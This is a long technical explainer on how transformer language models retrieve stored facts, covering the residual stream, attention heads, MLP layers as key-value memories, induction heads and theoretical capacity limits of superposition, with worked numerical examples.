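# How transformers retrieve stored information: the residual stream, attention heads and superposition

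## How a transformer works and what the account claims

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given a passage, it outputs a probability for every token (a word or fragment of a word) that might come next. Most such models, including the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, use an architecture called the transformer, introduced in 2017. After the words "Michael Jordan plays", a reasonably good model gives "basketball" a high probability. The model learned that fact in training, without a programmer entering it. Training adjusted a very large set of numbers until the network predicted its training text well, and the fact is stored somewhere in those numbers.

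Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer such networks, much as a programmer might reconstruct readable source code from a compiled program. Researchers in this field have an account of how a transformer retrieves a stored fact, which is easy to state once a few parts are defined.

### The parts

A transformer first looks up each token of the text in a learned table called the embedding, which supplies a vector, or list of numbers. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) compare this vector to a basic definition that ignores context. The vector supports little more than guesses from common two-word patterns, such as "pie" after "apple".

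From there on, each position in the text has its own vector, the residual stream, and the rest of the network works by adding to it. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the stream as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself and all the layers pass information through it. At any depth, it is the sum of the embedding and everything the layers so far have added. Whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer adds something that cancels it.

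A transformer alternates between two kinds of layer. An attention layer consists of several attention heads working in parallel, each of which moves information from one position to another. A head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at every position up to and including the current one, since heads in these models cannot read later text. It assigns large weights to positions whose keys match the query well. It then adds up the value vectors from all the positions it can read, in proportion to their weights, applies one more linear transformation and adds the result to the current position's stream. Separate matrices therefore determine where a head reads and what it copies. A head in the third layer can read the other positions only as they stand at that layer, before deeper layers have added to them.

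The other kind of layer, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, processes each position separately. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long, passes each number through a nonlinear function that suppresses low values, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original size. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron. A neuron's input weights define a pattern, its activation measures how well the current stream vector fits that pattern, and the neuron adds a fixed output vector to the stream, scaled by its activation. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the popular interpretation of this computation as a memory, with the input weights as keys and the output vectors as the stored values.

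After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream at the final position into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. Because the final stream is a sum, researchers can estimate how much each head or MLP layer contributed to the logit of "basketball".

*Weights* are the numbers that training sets and that stay fixed afterwards, namely the embedding table and all the matrices. *Activations* are the numbers the network computes for a particular input, such as the stream vectors and the neurons' values. A fact learned in training has to be in the weights, because nothing else is kept after training. But most of what researchers can observe during recall is activations, and much of the argument about factual recall comes from trying to infer one from the other.

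A *feature* is a property of the input that the model represents. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, found it hard to define the term satisfactorily and worked with several definitions. In practice, most researchers treat a feature as a direction in activation space, so a stream vector with a large component along the "basketball" direction represents the text as related to basketball. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), requires that the direction, or other geometric structure, causally affect the model's behavior as well as correlate with the property. It describes treating features as directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

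### Two kinds of retrieval

Studies of factual recall usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and attribute, such as (Michael Jordan, plays, basketball). The prompt gives the subject and the relation, and the model has to produce the attribute. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) uses the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", where the next token should be "Apple". The prompt doesn't contain the answer, so the model must recall it from its weights.

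A prompt might instead begin by explaining that the Michael Jordan next door plays the cello and, a paragraph later, break off after "Michael Jordan plays the". The answer is then in the text, and the model only needs to find it and copy it. This is retrieval from context, and the best-known mechanism for it is the induction head. As *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes, if token A came before token B earlier in the text and A appears again, the head attends to B and makes the model more likely to predict B next. Some induction heads match more loosely, on a translation or a rhyme. The weights hold the general procedure for copying but don't need to hold any information about the neighbour. Likewise, a chatbot can bring up a personal detail a user mentioned ten messages ago without having that detail stored in its weights.

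The two kinds of retrieval are easy to confuse, partly because both can end with an attention head carrying information to the last position. If a head carries "basketball" there, telling which kind of retrieval took place requires knowing whether "basketball" was in the prompt or some layer added it.

### The standard story

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) uses the phrase "Michael Jordan plays" to illustrate how a model recalls information stored in its weights. We can treat each word as one token.

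At the "Jordan" position, the embedding alone doesn't identify the person, since "Jordan" can also refer to a country, a river or many other people. An early attention head reads from the "Michael" position and adds a "Michael" feature to the stream at "Jordan". When the "Michael" and "Jordan" features are both present, MLP layers at that position add a feature for the person Michael Jordan, along with features that training has tied to him, including one for playing basketball. A later head at the "plays" position reads from the "Jordan" position and copies the basketball feature into the stream at "plays". The unembedding converts that feature into a high logit for "basketball".

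The lookup happens at "Jordan" rather than "Michael" because heads can't read from later positions, so the "Michael" position never receives any information about the surname. The last token of the subject's name is the first position where the whole name is available. The head that fetches the attribute can use only what earlier layers have written to the "Jordan" position, so an MLP layer must add the attribute before that head's layer.

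Geva and colleagues intervened in two older models and give an account in which the relation matters more. Early MLP layers add many attributes of the subject to the residual stream at the last subject token, including ones irrelevant to the prompt. Information about the relation moves to the last position, where it helps determine which attribute an attention head extracts. This step is harder to see in "Michael Jordan plays", because the last token is already the relation. In "Michael Jordan was born in", a head would have to extract a place instead of a sport from the same residual stream at "Jordan".

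People often summarize this by saying that attention heads move information and MLP layers store it, which is a fair description of what each mainly does. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) describe the division in nearly those terms, with MLP layers processing information within a position and attention layers moving and processing it between positions. MLP layers also have more room to store information, since they make up more than two thirds of a model's parameters, as Beckmann and Queloz point out.

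Taken strictly, though, the slogan is wrong, because a head transforms what it copies. If its matrices turn the "Michael Jordan" direction into the "basketball" direction, the head has done the lookup itself and the association is stored in its own weights. Geva and colleagues found traces of such subject-to-attribute mappings in heads for 30–40% of the extractions they examined. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) adds another kind of stored association, in heads that attend to the relation and largely ignore the subject. Such a head would respond to "plays" by raising the scores of football, tennis and basketball, whoever the sentence was about. That would explain the familiar cases in which a model's top candidates include answers of the right type that are false of the subject. MLP layers also do computation besides storing facts. For example, they combine "Michael" with "Jordan", which must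 happen before the model can retrieve any fact about the man.

### Three things called superposition

The simplest way for an MLP layer to store the fact that Michael Jordan played basketball would be a single neuron that responds to Michael Jordan and whose output vector points along "basketball". Beckmann and Queloz start their explanation from a similar idealised case, then add that features rarely line up with single neurons in practice, a mismatch usually explained by superposition.

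A space with a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand directions at exact right angles, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. A network can use these extra directions, but with some interference, so a strong reading on one feature produces faint false readings on others. The interference stays low as long as features are sparse, with only a few active at a time. For example, a sentence about the Eiffel Tower seldom involves quantum physics. Researchers use the word "superposition" for three different places in a transformer, and evidence about one does not automatically apply to the others.

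In the residual stream, the pressure comes from the number of components that use it. Elhage and Nanda's group worked out the proportions for a 50-layer model. If every MLP layer has four neurons per stream dimension, the first 25 layers contain a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and they have to communicate with the same number in the last 25. If most of the earlier neurons pass on distinct information, their directions have to overlap.

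*Among neurons*, superposition means that an MLP layer represents more features than it has neurons. Its visible symptom is polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes several ways to get such neurons without superposition. For instance, a layer might represent fewer features than it has neurons, but along perpendicular directions that don't line up with the neurons. Each neuron would then respond to several features, and a rotation would align each feature with its own axis. Barez and colleagues therefore still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

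*Across attention heads*, the claim is that a single pattern of moving information may be spread over several heads, while each head takes part in several patterns. *Further investigation of attention superposition*, by Jermyn, Olah and Conerly, studied a toy model that had to reproduce the behaviour of five heads with fewer than five. *Progress on Attention*, an informal report by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, studied a real 18-layer transformer. They trained two versions of a substitute for an attention layer, both built from learned features. In one version each feature could draw on several heads, and in the other each was tied to a single head. The tied version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, which they took as moderate evidence for superposition across heads. Luger and colleagues studied individual heads, including one in Claude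 Haiku 3.5 that links the two halves of a split year such as 1776, joins the pieces of long words, and helps to measure the width of a line of text. That head is therefore polysemantic, and the caution about neurons applies to it as well.

Superposition in the standard sense is a claim about how many features there are in a model's activations and how their directions overlap. It doesn't explain how the model stores a fact, which is a link between features and is held in the weights. Even if we were certain that "Michael Jordan" and "basketball" were two overlapping directions among a million, we still wouldn't know which matrix maps one to the other, or whether it does so through one neuron or five hundred. A network could in principle pack its stream with overlapping features and still keep a dedicated neuron for each fact. The essay on polysemanticity notes that weights can even memorise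 like a hash table, extracting arbitrary answers from the binary digits of the input with no meaningful features at all, although its author doubts that ordinary training would produce the specific constructions in the literature. Beckmann and Queloz use a separate term, computational superposition, for the same parameters carrying out several operations at once. Facts that share weights would be closer to this, and showing that they do would require separate evidence.

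Superposition can cause errors in recall. If the directions for two subjects overlap, a lookup meant for one will also activate slightly for the other.

### Five claims

The account of factual recall combines five claims, and any of them could fail while others stood.

1. **The residual stream is an additive shared channel.** Every head and MLP layer reads from it and adds to it, and components have no other way of affecting one another. This is close to a plain description of the architecture. What remains open is how much follows from it.

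2. **Heads carry and extract.** One head brings "Michael" to "Jordan", and another takes "basketball" from "Jordan" to "plays". The claim is about what trained models do, since the architecture permits plenty of other arrangements.

3. **MLP layers store.** The link from Michael Jordan to basketball is mainly in MLP weights, and the model uses it at the last subject token. Heads that hold associations of their own put pressure on the word "mainly".

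4. **Features are in superposition.** The model represents far more properties than it has dimensions or neurons, along overlapping directions, and puts up with the interference.

5. **This is how the model knows facts.** Beckmann and Queloz accept a version of this. On their view a learned link between the two features amounts to a form of understanding, and the sentence about Jordan expresses that link and is more than a likely string of words. The claim reaches well beyond the other four, which could all be true of a model that completes "Michael Jordan plays" correctly every time and can do nothing else with the fact.

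## What the architecture itself guarantees

The first of the five claims, that the residual stream is an additive shared channel, follows from how a transformer computes its output, so it needs no experiment. Elhage and colleagues worked out most of the consequences. Their algebra holds for any weights, including the random weights a network has before training, so we can't find where a trained model stores the fact about Michael Jordan from the algebra alone.

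### The final vector is a sum

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, writes an attention layer and the MLP layer after it as two updates to the stream vector x:

x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

If we substitute each step into the next, from the embedding up to the last layer, the final vector at a position comes out as

final stream = embedding + sum of all head outputs + sum of all MLP outputs

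The output of an attention layer is a sum with one term per head. Code usually concatenates the heads' outputs and multiplies them by one large matrix, but splitting that matrix into one block per head, multiplying each head's output by its own block and adding the results gives exactly the same answer.

To get the logit for "basketball", the model multiplies the final stream, entry by entry, with the row of the unembedding matrix for that token, and adds up the results. This is a dot product. If we call the row u, then because the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products,

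logit = u · embedding + sum of (u · head output) + sum of (u · MLP output)

*Direct logit attribution* means calculating these terms one by one. If a head's term is 3 and the others sum to 5, the head contributed 3 of the logit's 8. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 3 to every token's logit doesn't change the output probabilities. Researchers therefore often measure how much a component raises the right answer's logit relative to that of a particular wrong answer, such as "baseball".

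The first term connects a token to the next prediction without any layer in between. It can only reflect which tokens tend to follow which, but this includes a few things that look like knowledge, such as predicting "Obama" after "Barack".

We can also cut the sum off at some depth. The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the unembedding to the stream partway through the network. This gives the prediction the model would make if later layers added nothing (*What do your logits know?*, 2026). Readings from early layers can be misleading because those layers may represent information along different directions from the ones the unembedding uses, which *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) calls basis drift. The tuned lens corrects for this drift with a linear map trained separately for each layer. *MicroLens* (2026)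 also uses a newer J-lens, which replaces the trained map with the average effect that small changes at a layer have on the top of the network.

### What one attention head can do

Let W_Q, W_K and W_V be the matrices that produce a head's queries, keys and values, and W_O the one it applies to the result. For a head at position i, the score of an earlier position j is

score = x_i · (W_Qᵀ W_K) x_j

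Softmax turns the scores into attention weights A_ij, and the head's output at position i is

output = sum over j of A_ij (W_O W_V) x_j

An attention head's four matrices appear only in pairs, so two products describe the head. The QK matrix determines where it attends, and the OV matrix determines what it copies.

An attention head's query-key and output-value matrices are both large but have low rank. Each head's value vectors often have 64 or 128 entries. In a model with 4,096 stream dimensions and 128 per head, everything a head copies has to pass through 128 numbers, so 3,968 independent directions at the source have no effect on what it copies. The same limit applies to the comparison between queries and keys.

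Because QK and OV are separate, what a head copies from the "Jordan" position depends only on the stream at "Jordan", which is identical in "Michael Jordan plays" and "Michael Jordan was born in". The relation ("plays" or "was born in") can only change how strongly the head attends to that position. A single head therefore can't send "basketball" after one prompt and "Brooklyn" after the other. If it reads both attributes, it sends the same mixture after either prompt, only scaled differently. To give the right answer, the model needs different heads to attend after different relations, or later layers that pick out the relevant part.

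Elhage and colleagues found that in models with only a single attention layer, a head that makes "in mind" and "at bay" more likely after "keep" must also make "in bay" and "at mind" more likely.

If we hold the attention weights fixed, heads are linear, and we can multiply matrices along a path through the network. The product of one component's output weights and a later component's input weights is a *virtual weight*, which gives the strength of the connection between them, even with twenty layers in between. For example, suppose a neuron in layer 5 with output vector v fires at "Jordan". Through a head in layer 20, it raises the logit of "basketball" by u · (W_O W_V) v per unit of activation and attention, where u is the unembedding vector for "basketball". We can calculate this number without running the model, apart from the effect of normalisation. It covers only this one path, though,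 and a path through another MLP layer has no fixed strength because the MLP is nonlinear.

### A worked example

Suppose the stream has three entries and the head only one dimension. The direction for Michael Jordan is (1, 0, 0), and the stream at "Jordan" is (3, 0, 0). The head's W_V reads the first entry, and its W_O writes twice that number into the second entry. The OV matrix is then

| | Reads entry 1 | Reads entry 2 | Reads entry 3 |
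|---|---|---|---|
| **Writes entry 1** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Writes entry 2** | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Writes entry 3** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

and it turns (3, 0, 0) into (0, 6, 0). If the head at "plays" gives "Jordan" an attention weight of 0.5, it adds (0, 3, 0) to the stream there.

If the unembedding row for "basketball" is (0, 1, 0) and the row for "baseball" is (0, 0.6, 0.8), the head adds 3 to the logit of "basketball" and 1.8 to that of "baseball". The logit of "baseball" rises only because the two rows overlap. The difference of 1.2 multiplies the odds of "basketball" against "baseball" by about 3.3. Overlap between the directions for different subjects also causes errors. For another athlete, with the direction (0.2, 0, 0.98) and the same strength at the source, the same head would add 0.6 to the logit of "basketball".

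In this example the head itself holds the association. But we could get the same output from a head that only copies, if an earlier MLP layer had already added (0, 3, 0) at "Jordan":

| | The head holds the fact | An MLP layer holds the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Stream at "Jordan" | (3, 0, 0) | (3, 3, 0) |
| Entry the head reads | first | second |
| What the head adds at "plays" | (0, 3, 0) | (0, 3, 0) |
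| Head's direct contribution to "basketball" | 3 | 3 |
| MLP layer's direct contribution | 0 | 0 |

Direct logit attribution credits only the head in both cases, because the MLP layer wrote to the stream at "Jordan" and the prediction comes from the stream at "plays". So a large direct contribution from a head is weak evidence about where a model stores a fact. To tell the cases apart, we have to split the head's input into its component terms and see which of them the OV matrix turned into "basketball".

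### MLP layers as keys and values

With its biases left out, an MLP layer is also a sum, with one term per neuron:

MLP(x) = sum over i of f(k_i · x) v_i

Here k_i holds the input weights of neuron i, v_i is its output vector, and f is the nonlinear function. Many recent models, including the Llama family, use a gated version in which each neuron has a second set of input weights g_i:

MLP(x) = sum over i of f(g_i · x) (k_i · x) v_i

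The neuron's activation is now a product of two readings of the stream, so it can be strongly negative, in which case the neuron subtracts a multiple of its output vector. Large models also often divide an MLP layer into many smaller ones, called experts, and use only a few for each token. The layer's output is still a sum of output vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation, but the sum includes only neurons in the experts in use.

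The nonlinear function f lets a neuron respond to a combination of features. Suppose a neuron has an input weight of 1 for the "Michael" feature, a weight of 1 for the "Jordan" feature and a bias of −1, and f sets negative numbers to zero. Its activation is 1 when both features are present and 0 when only one is. A head with fixed attention can't do this, because its response to the two features together is always the sum of its responses to each.

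In the key-value reading of MLP layers, k_i is the key and v_i the value. The formula applies equally to random weights, so experiments are needed to show whether a trained layer stores anything meaningful this way. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) investigated this in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, using a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons per layer. They sampled ten neurons from each layer and found the 25 training passages that activated each neuron most. Graduate students then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of a neuron's 25 passages.

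In "Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories", annotators found at least one pattern for every one of the 160 neurons, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the passages fitted some pattern. In the lower layers, most patterns were superficial, such as passages ending in the word "substitutes". In the higher layers, patterns more often concerned meaning, such as text about television shows.

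The match between keys and values was much weaker. Geva and colleagues multiplied each neuron's output vector by the unembedding and checked whether the top token was the one that followed the passage that most activated the neuron. The two almost never matched in the first ten layers. In the upper layers, the match rate rose to 3.5% of neurons, compared with the 0.0004% expected by chance. A typical input activated hundreds of neurons per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from every neuron's top prediction.

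This is decent evidence that neurons detect patterns, though only one person annotated each neuron, and the top 25 passages show little about what a neuron does at moderate activations. The evidence that individual neurons store facts is much weaker. "Ends with 'substitutes'" is a pattern in text, without a subject or an attribute, and most predictions came from many neurons together. A follow-up paper, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022), found that individual output vectors often promote a recognisable group of words. The researchers used this to cut the toxicity of GPT-2's output by almost half, so the groups have some practical use, but a group of related words is less specific than a fact.

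### Copying from the prompt with two heads

The algebra explains more about retrieval from context, because in small models we can trace the whole mechanism in the weights. Suppose a prompt introduces a character called Zorvin Keth and later ends with "Zorvin". If the name is new, the model can't retrieve "Keth" from its weights. But if each name is a single token, the model can find "Keth" in the prompt using one attention head in each of two layers.

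In the first layer, a head at "Keth" attends to the previous token, "Zorvin", and copies it into the residual stream at "Keth", along directions separate from those for "Keth" itself. In the second layer, the induction head at the later "Zorvin" compares its query with keys built from these separate directions. The key at "Keth" matches, so the head attends to "Keth", and its OV matrix copies that token and raises its logit.

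This mechanism needs at least two attention layers, because without the first head, the key at "Keth" would carry no information about the token before it. Elhage's group call this arrangement K-composition, since one head's output feeds into another's keys.

If induction heads use this mechanism, two matrix products, one for matching and one for copying, should both tend to map a token to itself. Elhage and colleagues tested this in a two-layer model without MLPs by checking whether the products' eigenvalues were positive, a sign that a matrix preserves what it receives. All the induction heads scored near the maximum for both products. They later found a software bug in their measurements of composition. The corrected measurements still showed the main connection, but also showed that two of the induction heads relied on a head that reads several tokens back.

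Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied 34 models and made the much larger claim that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in models of any size. They measured in-context learning as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this gap jumped from under 0.15 nats (a unit of prediction error) to about 0.4 early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Induction heads appeared in the same window. One-layer models developed neither the jump nor induction heads until the researchers changed the architecture so that each key could include the previous token. That change also made the jump come earlier in deeper models.

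In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues had no such experiments for their largest models, and they described their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in those models as correlational. They also noted that other mechanisms that combine heads might form during the same period of training.

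Later work has narrowed the claim. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) removed the top 1% and 3% of induction heads and concluded that they were essential for learning a task from a few examples. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) studied 12 models and compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose outputs represent the task the examples demonstrate. The two groups barely overlapped, but heads that scored high on one measure tended to score fairly high on the other. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads while keeping the top function vector heads hurt performance about as much as removing random heads. On the measure Olsson's team used, however, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in all but the smallest models.

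The narrower claim that induction heads copy from the prompt has much better support. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) found that removing heads with high induction scores reduced models' ability to repeat lists in order more than removing random heads did. In *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), models given a built-in copying component developed 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) found that separate heads copy the meaning of whole words, so a model without its token-copying heads paraphrased text it would otherwise have repeated exactly.

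Even copying depends on more than attention. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) removed the top induction head in each of eight small models, and then the MLP layer beside it. Removing the MLP layer damaged copying about as much or more.

### Where the algebra falls short

The sum is exact only until normalisation. A transformer rescales the vector before each layer reads the stream and again before the unembedding. Most of this operation is linear, and we can fold it into the neighbouring weights, but the division by the vector's size depends on everything in the stream. In the worked example, suppose the final stream is (0, 3, 0) and the model divides it by its length. "Basketball" then leads "baseball" by 0.4. If another component adds (4, 0, 0), which has nothing to do with either sport, the length rises from 3 to 5 and the lead shrinks to 0.24. Researchers usually keep the scale fixed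 at its value from the original run. The terms then add up for that run, but they don't predict what would happen if a component were missing.

Direct attribution also leaves out a component's effects through later layers. Olsson and colleagues describe a head in layer 7 of a 40-layer model that attends to the matching word in another language but doesn't always raise the logit of the correct translation. They guess that later layers process its output further. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) tracked heads that favour copying during the training of OLMo-2-7B. The heads' direct contribution peaked at 0.71 nats and later fell to between 0.02 and 0.05 nats for most checkpoints, but silencing them had as large an effect after 1,049 billion tokens of training as after 168 billion.

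The architecture also doesn't provide a list of features. The stream has no preferred axes. If we rotated every stream vector and adjusted all the matrices that read from or write to the stream, the model would behave identically, so we have no reason to expect entry 512 to mean anything by itself. Training may align features with individual neurons, however, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately.

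An exact decomposition can still be a poor explanation. Just as we can write 3 as 5 − 2, one component of a model can add information that another erases. Elhage's group saw hints of neurons and heads that erase information. A large positive term may then make sense only alongside the large negative term that offsets it. The decomposition can also be too large to understand. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the full table of what one head copies has 2.5 billion entries. Even for a one-layer model, the group compared the result to "a giant pile of cards".

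### Designs that change the stream

Some recent models replace the single running sum that this algebra assumes with hyper-connections, which keep several parallel streams at each position. Each layer reads a weighted combination of the streams and distributes its output among them, and a learned matrix mixes the streams from one layer to the next. *mHC* (2025) points out that unrestricted mixing can distort the original signal over many layers. The four-stream model in *Motif 3* (2026) restricts the mixing matrix to nonnegative entries, with each row and column adding up to one.

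That restriction preserves part of the algebra. Since the columns add up to one, mixing moves information between streams without changing their total, which is still a running sum of weighted layer outputs. But mixing also carries what a layer writes to one stream into the others, and the weights vary from token to token. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) warns that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and don't transfer directly. It is unclear how much this matters in practice. *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (2026) cites work in which one stream carried most of the signal, but found limited evidence of a dominant stream in its own fine-tuned models.

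Attention Residuals depart further from the plain sum. *Depth Memory* (2026) describes each layer's input as a weighted average of the embedding and earlier layer outputs, with weights from a softmax over depth. A later layer can therefore ignore an earlier output without any component having to cancel it. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses a version that needs fewer computing resources, keeping ordinary sums within blocks of eight layers and applying the weighting between blocks.

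A third design adds an explicit memory. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary transformers waste early layers on recognising names. They cite a model that took six layers to get from "Wales" as a country to Diana, Princess of Wales. Their module, Engram, uses the last two or three tokens to look up vectors in a large table. It multiplies the result by a number between 0 and 1, based on how well the result fits the current stream, then processes it lightly and adds it to the stream.

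Cheng and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model with 5.7 billion parameters in such tables, then switched the tables off. The model kept 29–44% of its original performance on tests of factual knowledge and 81–93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the prompt. Switching off the tables thus impaired recall from weights much more than retrieval from context, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that the tables are the model's main store of facts.

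However, the tables might mainly identify the subject of a question, while later layers hold its attributes. A table indexed by three tokens is well suited to recognising "Alexander the Great", but a question about him usually puts more words between his name and the answer. Switching off the tables would ruin recall either way. The researchers also caution that this test may exaggerate the damage, because the model never trained without its tables. Engram scored only 1.9 and 0.2 points higher than a model of the same size without tables on two tests of factual recall, TriviaQA and PopQA, but 5.0 points higher on a set of reasoning tasks. The tables may therefore have changed where the model keeps its facts, or how it reaches them, more than how many it can recall.

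## How many features and facts can fit, in theory

For the third and fourth claims to hold, the stream must represent far more features than it has dimensions, and the MLP weights must store a very large number of facts. We can estimate how many features and facts can fit without training a model by assuming that features point in random directions. Training doesn't pick directions at random, so these estimates indicate what is possible rather than describe any real model.

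### Nearly perpendicular directions

The overlap of two unit vectors (vectors of length 1) is their dot product, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. For two random unit vectors in d dimensions, the overlap averages zero and has a typical size of about 1/√d. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, that is 1/64, or about 0.016.

Suppose k features are active, each with strength 1, and we read off a feature that is absent. The reading should be zero, but each active feature adds an error of about 0.016, which can be positive or negative. These errors partly cancel, so the total error grows with the square root of k and is about √(k/d). With 40 active features it is 0.1, and with 400 it is 0.31.

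A typical false reading of 0.1 is easy to tell from a present feature's reading of 1, but a model has to avoid mistakes on all its features at once. Among a million absent features, the largest false reading is nearly five times the typical one, or about 0.5 with 40 active features and 1.5 with 400. A stream of 4,096 dimensions could just about hold a million features if 40 were active at a time and later layers filtered out readings below 0.5. With 400 active, some absent features would give stronger readings than features that are present.

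The supply of directions is much less of a problem. The chance that two random unit vectors overlap by more than ε is at most 2e^(−dε²/2), and m vectors form about m²/2 pairs. So if m is below e^(dε²/4), we expect less than one pair over the limit, which means that some set of m vectors has none. For 4,096 dimensions this gives:

| Largest overlap allowed | Number of directions |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 28,000 |
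| 0.15 | 10 billion |
| 0.20 | 600 million billion |

The method is useless at small tolerances. With an allowed overlap of 0.05, it guarantees only 13 directions, fewer than the 4,096 perpendicular ones already available. But the tolerance is squared in the exponent, so the guaranteed number grows quickly as the tolerance increases and soon exceeds anything a model could need.

The estimate of 0.5 was for a typical set of 40 active features. In an unlucky set, the other features' directions could all lean towards the feature we are reading, so the errors would add up instead of cancelling. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, asked how many dimensions a model needs if simple dot products must give accurate readings for every possible set of k active features out of m. If no two directions overlap by more than ε/k, the total error stays below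 ε, and keeping the overlaps that small takes on the order of k² log m dimensions. They also proved that no other arrangement does much better. For a typical set, Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, showed that the number of dimensions needed grows only as k log m. With a million features, 40 of them active, and errors below a half, random directions need about 4,400 dimensions in the typical case and about 350,000 in the worst case.

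Garg and his coauthors also point out that, contrary to a common picture of superposition, the directions of different features can overlap substantially, as long as the vector a model uses to *read* each feature is nearly perpendicular to the directions of the others. If the directions for "cat" and "happy" overlap, the model can read "cat" along a third direction that is perpendicular to "happy". So overlapping directions alone don't show that a model confuses two features.

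### Computing with overlapping features

A transformer has to combine features as well as represent them. Its MLP layers compute a logical AND of features such as "Michael" and "Jordan", and they have to do this for a great many names. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) points out that the toy models that made superposition well known involve almost no computation of this kind.

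Computing the AND of every pair of m features takes about m²/2 neurons if each pair has its own neuron. Hänni and colleagues instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, with a bias that makes it fire only when at least two of them are present. Each pair shares several neurons, and the average of their activations approximates the pair's AND. These neurons also fire for other pairs, but when few features are active, most of the neurons in the average are unaffected. If each input feature has its own axis, the number of neurons needed grows only as a power of log m.

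In a deep network, though, small errors in one layer enter the next and can grow exponentially. Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate the AND layers with layers that reduce these errors. This lets a network with d neurons per layer imitate a logical circuit with about d^1.5 features per layer. For 4,096 neurons, that is about 262,000 features per layer, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, got close to d² with a different construction, which assumes only a few inputs are active. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) attributes the higher capacity to thresholding after each stage.

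Adler and Shavit also proved an upper limit with a counting argument. If an architecture can compute any list of m′ ANDs given the right weights, each list needs its own setting of the weights, and there are so many lists that specifying one takes about m′ log m′ bits. A layer of n neurons has about n² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, the layer can compute at most about n²/log n features, or around 2 million for 4,096 neurons if we ignore the constant. The limit has the same form even if the network is allowed some errors. So although a layer can represent exponentially many features, the number it can compute is roughly limited by its number of parameters.

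*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) works out the constants for a single layer that reads the AND of every pair of features from one vector with random feature directions. For a million features with 40 active, its formulas give between 7,200 and 11,200 dimensions, depending on the neurons' biases and how strictly one counts errors. That is about twice as many as it takes to read the features themselves.

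All of these constructions use yes-or-no features, only a few of which are active at once. Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may also rely on features that have continuous values or are active most of the time.

### Storing facts in one matrix

A fact links two features, and the simplest place to store many such links is a single matrix. Let each fact have a key vector k (for Michael Jordan, say) and a value vector v (for basketball), all of them random unit vectors. The matrix v kᵀ turns k into v. Adding up one such matrix for each of N facts gives an *associative memory*:

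W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + v_N k_Nᵀ

If we multiply W by the key of fact j, we get

W k_j = v_j + sum over i ≠ j of (k_i · k_j) v_i

The first term is the right value and the rest is interference. To pick an answer, we take the dot product of this output with every candidate value, much as the unembedding scores tokens. The first term adds 1 to the right value's score. Every other fact adds noise to each candidate's score, equal to the overlap between two keys times the overlap between two values. Each overlap is about 1/√d, so their product is about 1/d, and N such products with random signs add up to about √N/d.

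For d = 1,000, the matrix has a million entries, and the results are:

| | 10,000 pairs | 100,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the right value, before noise | 1 | 1 |
| Typical noise in each score | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| Typical score of the best wrong value | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Lookups that return the right value | practically all | about 1 in 10 |

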